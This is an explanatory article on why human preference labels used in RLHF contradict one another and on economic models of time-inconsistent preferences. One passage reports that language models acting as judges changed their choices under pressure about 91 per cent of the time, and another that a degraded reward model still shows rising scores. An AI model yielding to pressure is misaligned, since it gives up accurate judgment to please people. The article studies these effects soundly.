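# Inconsistent human preference labels in training AI systems, and whether time-inconsistent preferences should be corrected

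## How preference labels train a model, and what makes them inconsistent

A preference label records that a person judged one of two outputs of an AI system better than the other. Developers collect these labels because much of what they want from a system, such as a helpful answer or a tactful summary, is hard to define in code, while most people can say which of two attempts comes closer. Training a model to produce the outputs that people's labels favour is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. In that study, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

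Labels contradict one another because people disagree about the same pair, change their answers from one day to the next, and make choices they later regret. Newer training methods avoid some of this by using software to check whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that human labels remain central to safety training, personalization and model evaluation, where no such check exists.

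### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with a maths problem that is due in the morning. Output A is a full solution, and output B is a hint that leaves the work to the student. The developer shows both outputs to raters and collects 100 labels, of which 70 favour A.

Using a hundred labels on one pair makes the arithmetic easier to follow, but real datasets have fewer labels per pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine outputs yield 36 comparisons.

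To turn the labels into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every output a hidden score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. As Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

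The scores come from a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, using the loss −log P(chosen over rejected) for each label. If the model currently gives probability p to A being preferred, each label for A raises the gap between the scores of A and B in proportion to 1 − p, and each label for B lowers it in proportion to p. Labels that the model gave a lower probability therefore have a larger effect. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, the effects balance when 70 × (1 − p) = 30 × p, which gives p = 0.7 and a fitted gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

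In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model near its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for an output is proportional to the output's starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's score. With β at 1, a score gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a full solution over a hint by 7/3. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 4,800, so a model that began by writing solutions and hints equally often would almost never give a hint, although labelers preferred the hint in 30 of 100 labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn of this effect, in which errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a language model optimizes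 against it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula for the ideal trained model so that an output's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the labels directly. In the student's case, training would raise the probability of A relative to B until the gap between their scores reached 0.85, so DPO would fit the 70 to 30 split regardless of what caused it.

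### Four ways to get 70 out of 100

The split has at least four possible histories.

All the raters might prefer the full solution, A, but find the work dull and click at random 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 labels, the 40 careful clicks all go to A and the 60 random ones split evenly, so A ends with 70. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the preference it is meant to record, and in this case it is 30 per cent.

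The raters may instead all be careful. Seventy are students who want to get the problem done, and thirty are teachers who want the student to learn. Each rater would repeat their own answer every time they were asked.

The developer might instead have used two versions of the question. Fifty raters saw "Which answer solves the problem?" and all chose A. The other 50 saw "Which answer helps the student more?" and only 20 chose A. If the two groups had swapped questions, many raters would have chosen differently.

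In the last case, every rater is a student who prefers A the evening before the deadline but prefers B when looking back a week later. The developer happened to collect 70 labels that evening and 30 a week later.

The reward model receives the same data in each case. The fitted gap is 0.85 and the lowest average loss is 0.61 per label, so neither number distinguishes the cases. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model as input. Their examples include who the rater was, random noise in the rater's judgment, the criterion the rater applied, and the day or month on which the rater answered. They prove that standard training merges all of it into one ranking by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each output by its average chance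 of beating the others. Halpern and colleagues say this rule favours compromise outputs that nobody much objects to. They also report that many developers keep only the majority vote on each pair, which removes even the size of the minority from the data.

The developer's conclusion should depend on which history produced the labels. With the careless raters, A is better for everyone, and the true preference is stronger than 0.85. With the students and teachers, no single output suits everyone, and the winner depends on how many of each group the developer recruits. With the two questions or the two dates, the winner depends on how many labels come from each. If the developer had gathered 30 labels on the evening and 70 a week later, the hint would have won by the same 0.85. Collecting ten thousand labels instead of a hundred would only make the estimate more precise.

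### Disagreement between people and error within a person

Conflicting preferences do the most harm when the people who give the labels differ from those who depend on the product. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they may need to afford college.

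Raters can seem to have different preferences when they have only interpreted the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that raters asked to pick the more "helpful" answer may take the word to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Because each rater applies one meaning consistently, checking whether they give the same answer twice will not reveal the problem. Clarifying the question would fix this, whereas a real difference in values might call for a system that adapts to each user.

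Developers often report how frequently raters agree with each other. InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected if every comparison split 84 to 16. An agreement rate cannot distinguish opposed tastes from carelessness. In the example, two raters picked at random agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) whether the cause is random clicking or a division between students and teachers. Asking the same person twice does distinguish the two causes, because a steady rater always repeats the first answer and a careless one does so only 58 per cent of the time.

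From the beginning, Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error in their reward model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a rater answered at random, however obvious the better clip. The plain Bradley-Terry formula includes no such constant error rate. It assumes that people are inconsistent when two outputs are nearly equal in merit and hardly ever when the gap is wide. If that is right, inconsistent labels show how strong a preference is. A rater who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

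They object that other things can produce the same wavering. In one dataset they found a person who had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" on three occasions, on a scale up to 100, and had given it 10, 50 and 100. This person probably had no preference about the reply, rather than a weak one, and gave a number because the task required it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and a formula that treats every label as a noisy measurement of a hidden score cannot account for them. Finding out how common they are requires datasets in which the same person judges the same thing twice.

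### Reversals that come from the question

A preference reversal occurs when a person's preference between the same two options changes depending on when or how they are asked. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people will choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher. The usual explanation is that people often have no settled ranking and form a preference from whatever the question brings to mind.

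Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from safety data. One person rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for instructions on how to increase a nuclear reactor's output by manipulating its boron controls while defeating the safety systems. The requests were equally dangerous, but the person rated the first 100 out of 100 for harm and the second 0.

A case like this cannot show by itself that the wording was the cause, since the rater may have misread one request. An experiment by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, provides better evidence. They taught subjects the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then had them compare pairs of routes using a randomly assigned question. Some answered "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted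 labels towards routes that earned more points within the segment shown, with less weight on where the vehicle ended up. The shift was small but statistically significant. A third wording, about "better decision-making", had no significant effect. With nine subjects per group, the experiment is weak evidence of the effect's size, though the direction makes sense. A label can reflect a judgment of the outcome or of the decision, depending partly on the question. In the researchers' lottery example, winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

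Random errors and reversals of this kind need different remedies. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) explains that independent errors cancel over many labels, at least enough for the better output to come out ahead, while the effect of a question's wording does not, because it pushes everyone who reads the question the same way. A developer who uses one wording throughout will get consistent labels and may never notice that another wording would have reversed them.

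### Reversals that come with time

A student may want the solution tonight but next week wish they had been given the hint, without having been careless or swayed by phrasing. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when a person prefers a plan now but will reject it later, despite learning nothing new. A common cause is present bias, which is giving extra weight to what happens immediately compared with everything later. Models represent this bias through the way they discount delayed rewards.

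Early RLHF did not model how raters discount over time. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that their formula leaves out discounting, which amounts to assuming that the rater does not care when in a clip good things happen. They add that one could instead infer a rater's discounting from the data. The omission hardly matters for two-second clips, but it matters more when the output is advice whose effects take weeks to arrive and the rater labels it from an impression formed in the first minute.

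Preferences also change for reasons other than impatience. Reinforcement learning assumes that a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward, but Lambert notes that human preferences drift with experience. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, lists some well-documented mechanisms: people come to like what they see often, return to what has pleased them before, and enjoy any improvement less as time passes. A rater who works through hundreds of comparisons may have different tastes by the end of the day, but training treats the early and late labels as independent measurements of one fixed quantity.

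Raters can also change their minds for good reason. For example, a rater might pick the full solution, then learn that its third line contains an error and pick the hint. The two labels conflict, but the rater's underlying preference is consistent, because they wanted correct help both times and knew more the second time. The later label should replace the earlier one. But unless the developer recorded what the rater knew, the dataset contains only one vote for each output.

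In practice the line can be hard to draw, because people learn things as time passes. A student who fails the exam has learned something about the consequences of copying solutions. A partial test is whether the student could have foreseen the regret. If, on the evening before the deadline, the student would have said "I'll wish I had taken the hint" and still took the solution, then nothing the student learned afterward explains the regret.

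Contradictions like this raise two questions. The first is what they reveal about the person. The student who chose the solution and regretted it may have wanted the solution, wanted to learn, or wanted both at different times. The second is how training should treat the two labels. Weighting them equally, as the standard loss does, is already a choice. Giving the evening's label less weight is another, and someone would have to decide that the student was wrong that evening about what to want.

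## How often people contradict their own labels

Most preference datasets contain only one label per person for each pair of outputs, because repeating a question costs developers as much as asking a new one. Researchers have therefore had to provoke contradictions deliberately, or search existing data for people who happened to answer the same question twice.

### Swapped choices

To get people to contradict their own choices, psychologists ask them to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swap the photographs, and ask them to explain the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge adapted this method to preference labels. Fifty paid participants recruited through the site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels that the AI company Anthropic collected. After some of the choices, a new page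 showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, close to the 87 per cent in the original experiment with faces. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

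Wu switched the text after participants had recorded their labels and did not ask them to choose again, so the 91 per cent does not measure how often people reversed their choices. Language models sorted the written justifications by which response they described, and Wu's team checked the results by hand. The justification matched the substituted response in only 21 per cent of swaps. In 34.5 per cent it matched the response the participant had really chosen, so some memory of the choice remained. Another 35.5 per cent were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who had never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them probably noticed at the time and said nothing, since paid workers have little reason to dispute what the software shows them.

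The experiment suggests that many people hold these preferences weakly enough to accept the opposite choice a few seconds later. It is less clear how many would do so in ordinary labelling work, because professional labelling tools often keep both responses on screen and ask for no justification. Wu accepts that the undetected share may differ there.

Language models that do the same job have a different weakness, which is giving in to pressure. Wu had fifteen models compare responses, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine corrected the claim almost every time, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. But when Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time.

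### Different scores for the same thing

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unprovoked contradictions in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. PRISM (2024) contains scores for chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests on how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer each one helpfully.

To find repeated questions, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, they paired prompts whose lists scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person.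 By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

Both figures include people who did not contradict themselves. The PRISM search matched prompts, but people were scoring replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. Someone who scores a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is consistent. A wider search of PRISM gave a rate of about 55 per cent, but if it also mixed different replies to one prompt, much of that rate comes from people telling better answers from worse ones.

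Similar prompts in PluriHarms often differ by design, because Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed request, from harmless to plainly dangerous, and kept up to two from each set. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of those pairs deserved equal scores and that one request was worse in each of the other four. In one of those four, for example, one prompt is a question about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. According to the breakdown in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

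The three equivalent pairs therefore give the fairest estimate. On these pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent. These figures are averages, and the rates varied widely between topics.

| Topic of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores were over 30 points apart |
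|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

### Carelessness as an explanation

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompts, which they offer as evidence against the simplest explanation, that people weren't paying attention. Li and colleagues hid three checks among the requests, each instructing the reader to give a score within a certain range, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. The remaining 100 gave an average score of 92 to a few plainly dangerous requests and 7 to a few plainly harmless ones.

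Three checks in a session that typically lasted an hour cannot rule out occasional lapses in attention. The differences between topics are better evidence that random clicking doesn't explain most of the large gaps. A person who clicks at random is about as likely to produce a large gap on the Goldman Sachs prompts as on the reactor prompts. Only 5 per cent of people had a large gap on the Goldman Sachs prompts, so random clicking probably accounts for about a fifth of the large gaps on the other two topics. People may have skimmed the technical prompts more, but then the content would still help to explain the contradictions.

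Developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency. Most annotators fell along a continuous range rather than into a reliable group and an unreliable one.

### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

Attentive people who contradict themselves may have had no fixed opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded this in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some policy questions bore little relation to their earlier ones. He called many of these answers non-attitudes, given to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference, by contrast, is based on real considerations, but the person weighs them only when asked and may weigh them differently the next time.

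Ghafouri and colleagues tried to separate the two in PRISM. They took the 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, to the same prompt, from the same model, and sorted them into four groups.

They classed 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. When a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored the reply 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases were measurement artifacts, meaning the person had probably misread the reply or misunderstood the task. In one, the chatbot had only repeated the user's message, and the scores were 47 and 1. The last case was a genuine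 but unsettled view about a chatbot's agreement with a political statement, which the person scored 63 and 85.

The groups need different remedies. A developer can fix a confusing task, and might ask about accuracy and tone separately if people keep switching between them. Rewording won't help when someone has no preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues would drop these labels, called non-attitudes, or give them less weight.

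The evidence for the sorting is thin, though. The researchers never asked the raters what they were thinking. They inferred each case's group from its content, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and small talk as non-attitudes. Some of those raters may have had a stable view that "Hi there!" is a fine reply to "Hello" but not known what number to give it. And because all 44 cases were contradictions, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

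### Choosing, pricing and scoring

People who choose between two outputs don't have to pick a number, but their choice may not match the scores they would have given. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while choosing makes people think more about their chance of winning. Neither answer is necessarily a mistake, and it isn't obvious which one is the real preference.

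Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar effect in feedback on language models. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The two methods gave different results for 59 per cent of 500 pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is likely when the scale has only seven points. The methods produced opposite winners in 14 per cent of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

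Not all of that third is self-contradiction, because the annotators who scored the answers may not be the ones who compared them. Even when people used the same method, one annotator's comparisons matched the majority view of three others only 63 per cent of the time. But the explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected suggest that the method also mattered. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense.

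The method of judging also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on a language model's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 candidate answers. They measured how often the selected answers beat those of a fixed rival. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, so the score-trained model did better. The models date from 2023, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 by changing only the wording of a comparison.

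### Whether the errors average out

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting thousands of labels cancels out only the random errors, and their data include one case where the errors cancelled and one where they did not. On the app prompts, 22 per cent of people scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the average scores differed by only about one point, so the errors did cancel. On the reactor prompts, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and adding more raters would not have removed that difference.

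Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful. They measured consistency across the whole of PluriHarms by grouping the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent half flipped 18.6 per cent of the verdicts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts for that comparison, or 11 per cent of the 150, and another 11 prompts that flipped when only the less consistent half voted. The two counts add up to just under 19 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure may combine them.

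This measure of consistency is looser than asking the same question twice. A person who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will give varied scores within the theme. Someone who rates every risky request near 100 will look consistent, partly because the scale ends there. The link between consistency and severity could therefore partly reflect how people use the scale. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

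To test how much reversed labels damage reward models, Wu randomly reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). On test pairs with their labels intact, Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred output and the other one, and pairwise accuracy, which is how often the preferred output scores higher. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and reversing about 33 per cent halved Gemma's. But DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a reversal rate of 10 per cent, 2.5 points at 20 per cent and 4.5 points at 30 per cent.

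Suppose 90 of 100 labels favour output A over output B, which gives a fitted gap of ln(90/10), or 2.2. Reversing one label in five at random moves 18 votes from A to B and 2 from B to A. Output A still wins by 74 to 26, so accuracy stays the same, but the gap falls to 1.05.

The loss of 4.5 points of accuracy at a reversal rate of 30 per cent is still more serious than it looks. At 50 per cent, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. The loss at 30 per cent was therefore about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. The model trained at that rate also ranked a fifth of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

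Reversals did the most damage when Wu concentrated them on close comparisons. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is a concern because people are most likely to waver when two outputs are close. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas a rater who can't decide would still pick the original winner about half the time.

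To test the effect on a system's outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model select the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the selections. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed selected answers that were no better than random ones. Its own scores still rose as it chose from more candidates, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

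The 16 and 33 per cent thresholds are not safe limits for other projects. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, and the deliberate reversals came on top of those. Both reward models were also small. Commercial models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters and may tolerate more errors. The reversal rate in ordinary labelling is also unknown, because the swap experiment counted unnoticed substitutions rather than changed answers.

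### The time between two answers

These contradictions arose over short periods or between different ways of asking. Wu's participants saw the swapped response within seconds of choosing, and the PluriHarms annotators typically finished in about an hour. PRISM contains repeated scores from separate occasions, but none of these studies follows the same annotators over long periods. They measure instability rather than present bias, which would shift people's answers towards whatever benefits them immediately. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting don't show this pattern.

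Repeating questions would be a cheap way to start. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of items again, at least 20 items later. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Their most thorough design asks the same people to label 20 to 30 per cent of the items again after one or two weeks. Even this design would detect present bias only if the benefits of the two outputs arrived at different times. The student from the first section, for example, would have to compare the full solution with the hint both the evening before the deadline and weeks before it.

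## Models of preferences that reverse with time

If present bias affects preference labels, a person's choice between the same two outputs should shift in a predictable direction as the outputs' benefits get closer in time. Economists derive such predictions from a discount function, d(t), the weight a person puts on a reward t days away. A reward now has a weight of 1.

### Three discount functions

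Under exponential discounting, d(t) = δ^t, where δ is usually a little below 1. If δ is 0.99, each extra day of delay takes 1 per cent off the reward's remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away.

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward delayed by t days by d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the first day of delay halves the reward's value, while moving it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its value by only about 3 per cent.

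Suppose someone with k = 1 can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 110/2 = 55 to them, so they take the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so they would rather wait the extra day. The two payments become equally attractive when the $100 is nine days away, and after that the person prefers the $100. Few people are as impatient as k = 1 implies, but smaller values of k produce the same kind of reversal with different amounts.

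Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or the beta-delta model, gives rewards now a weight of 1 and rewards t periods later a weight of βδ^t. Present bias means that β is below 1, and at β = 1 the formula is exponential. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.) Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation treats the next, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in 1997, as *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) recounts. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person prefers $100 now. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth $55 and $50, so the person prefers the $110. The preference reverses only on the day the $100 becomes available, because until then β reduces both rewards equally.

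### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only kind under which the passage of time alone never reverses a preference. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) call a discount function consistent if adding the same delay to two sequences of rewards never changes how the function ranks them.

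The choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next depends on the ratio d(t+1)/d(t), the share of value that remains after one more day of waiting. The person waits if this ratio is above 100/110, or about 0.91. Under exponential discounting the ratio is always δ, so the person makes the same choice at every distance. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the ratio rises from 0.5 today to 0.97 at 30 days, so the person takes the $100 if it is available today but waits for the $110 if the choice is 30 days away. Whenever the ratio varies with t, the person's preference reverses for some pair of amounts. Reversals are ruled out for all amounts only if the ratio is the same every day, which means d(t) = δ^t.

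Preferences can also reverse in favour of the later reward as time passes. A planner might fully count rewards up to 14 days ahead and ignore later ones. Today they would choose $100 on day 14 over $110 on day 15. Tomorrow, when both dates fall within 14 days, they would prefer the $110.

Strotz's result assumes that people apply the same discount function every day, measuring delays from that day. Someone whose patience changes from month to month can reverse a preference even if they discount exponentially on any given day.

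### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate use a gym membership to show what an inconsistent agent might do. (An agent is any person or program that makes decisions.) Buying the membership has a reward of −1. At the next step the agent can exercise, for a reward of −16, and at the step after that it enjoys the benefits, worth 30. The agent can also go home before buying or before exercising, which ends the story with a reward of 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

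−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

The agent therefore prefers to buy and exercise, but after buying it prefers to go home. What it does depends on whether it foresees this change and whether it can stick to a plan:

- A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy.
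- A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, because it keeps to the preferences it had at the start.

The beta-delta model gives the same behaviour. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6 at the start, and exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 after the purchase. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 6 more at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise, which economists call a commitment device. An exponential discounter does not need one, because if buying and exercising is worthwhile at the start, exercising is still worthwhile after the purchase.

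Many people fall between naive and sophisticated. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* represents them with another number, β̂, the person's belief about their future β. In the gym example, an agent expects to exercise if 30 × β̂ is more than 16, which means β̂ must be above about 0.53. An agent whose true β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.55 will waste the membership fee, as a fully naive agent would.

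The resolute agent does best only by the preferences it had at the start. After the purchase, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so by its current preferences it makes the wrong choice. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences are inconsistent, there is no unambiguous sense in which one course of action is better than another. Calling the resolute agent's behaviour correct means favouring the earlier preference, and the discount function gives no reason to do so. An agent's values are also hard to infer from its behaviour, since someone who watched the naive agent go home might conclude that it cared little about fitness.

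### Two selves in one person

In a discounting model, a person disagrees with their earlier or later self. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that the conflict takes place within a single moment. They described a person as a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can restrain a doer with rules that limit the doer's options, or by changing what the doer finds rewarding, for instance through guilt.

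In 2006 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published a model in which a patient long-run self can use effort to overrule an impulsive short-run self. The effort required increases with the amount of immediate pleasure the short-run self has to give up.

Suppose the gym member has already paid and the long-run self doesn't discount. To the long-run self, exercising is worth 30 − 16 = 14. The short-run self would rather go home and avoid the 16 units of discomfort. If overruling the short-run self reduces the value of exercising by half of that discomfort, or 8, exercising is still better by 6. If the person has had a stressful day and the reduction doubles to 16, going home is better by 2. The delays and rewards are the same on both days, so a fixed discount function would produce the same choice.

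The two kinds of model also differ on temptations that people resist. In the two-self model, when overruling the short-run self costs 8, the person exercises anyway but would pay up to 8 to remove the option of going home, because resisting it is unpleasant. A sophisticated discounter would pay for a commitment device only if they would otherwise give in. Researchers have since used the idea of two selves to study why people spend more time on online platforms than they want to.

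### Experiments with animals, snacks and work

The psychologist George Ainslie found preference reversals in pigeons. The birds usually pecked for a small amount of food immediately instead of waiting a few seconds for more. When Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein added the same delay to both amounts, the birds switched to the larger one. In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie also gave pigeons a key that, if pecked beforehand, removed the small, immediate option. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked it. They may have learned this by trial and error without foreseeing their own impatience, but a sophisticated agent would do the same.

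Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, looked for preference reversals in people. They asked 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The options were fruit, chocolate bars and salty snacks. On delivery, the researchers let everyone choose again, and people chose far more unhealthy snacks than they had in advance.

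The snacks arrive at the same time, unlike the $100 and $110. Read and van Leeuwen explain the reversal by the timing of the benefits. Suppose β = 0.5, fruit is worth 25 now and 200 later, and chocolate is worth 100 now and 100 later. When the choice is immediate, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future and are halved, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100. A chatbot's full solution and its hint likewise reach the student at the same time, but more of the hint's value comes later.

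A later Dutch study suggests that random error does not explain these reversals. According to Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), about half the participants intended to choose fruit over a candy bar or a waffle. A week later, 27 per cent of that group took an unhealthy snack, while over 90 per cent of those who had intended to take an unhealthy snack did so. Random error would have moved people in both directions at similar rates. But the participants had only stated an intention, and some may have named fruit to make a good impression.

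In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tested for present bias using tedious work. For $100 at the end of seven weeks, 102 participants at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed to copy out blurry Greek letters and to clear lines in the computer game Tetris. In week 1, participants divided the work between weeks 2 and 3 at varying exchange rates. For example, a task done in week 2 might replace half a task in week 3, or one and a half. In week 2, when part of the work was due that day, they divided it again. They then had to complete one of their divisions, chosen at random.

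Participants assigned about 9 per cent more work to week 2 when they chose a week in advance than when they chose on the day. Someone who planned 25 tasks, for example, would cut them to about 23 on the day.

In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether the next draw would favour their earlier or later division. When the choice was free, 59 per cent chose the earlier division, and they tended to be the people who had shown present bias. This is better evidence than the reversals alone, because people who expected to have good reasons for changing their minds would want to keep that option open. But the researchers found demand for commitment only when it cost nothing, so most participants either didn't expect to change their plans much or didn't mind doing so.

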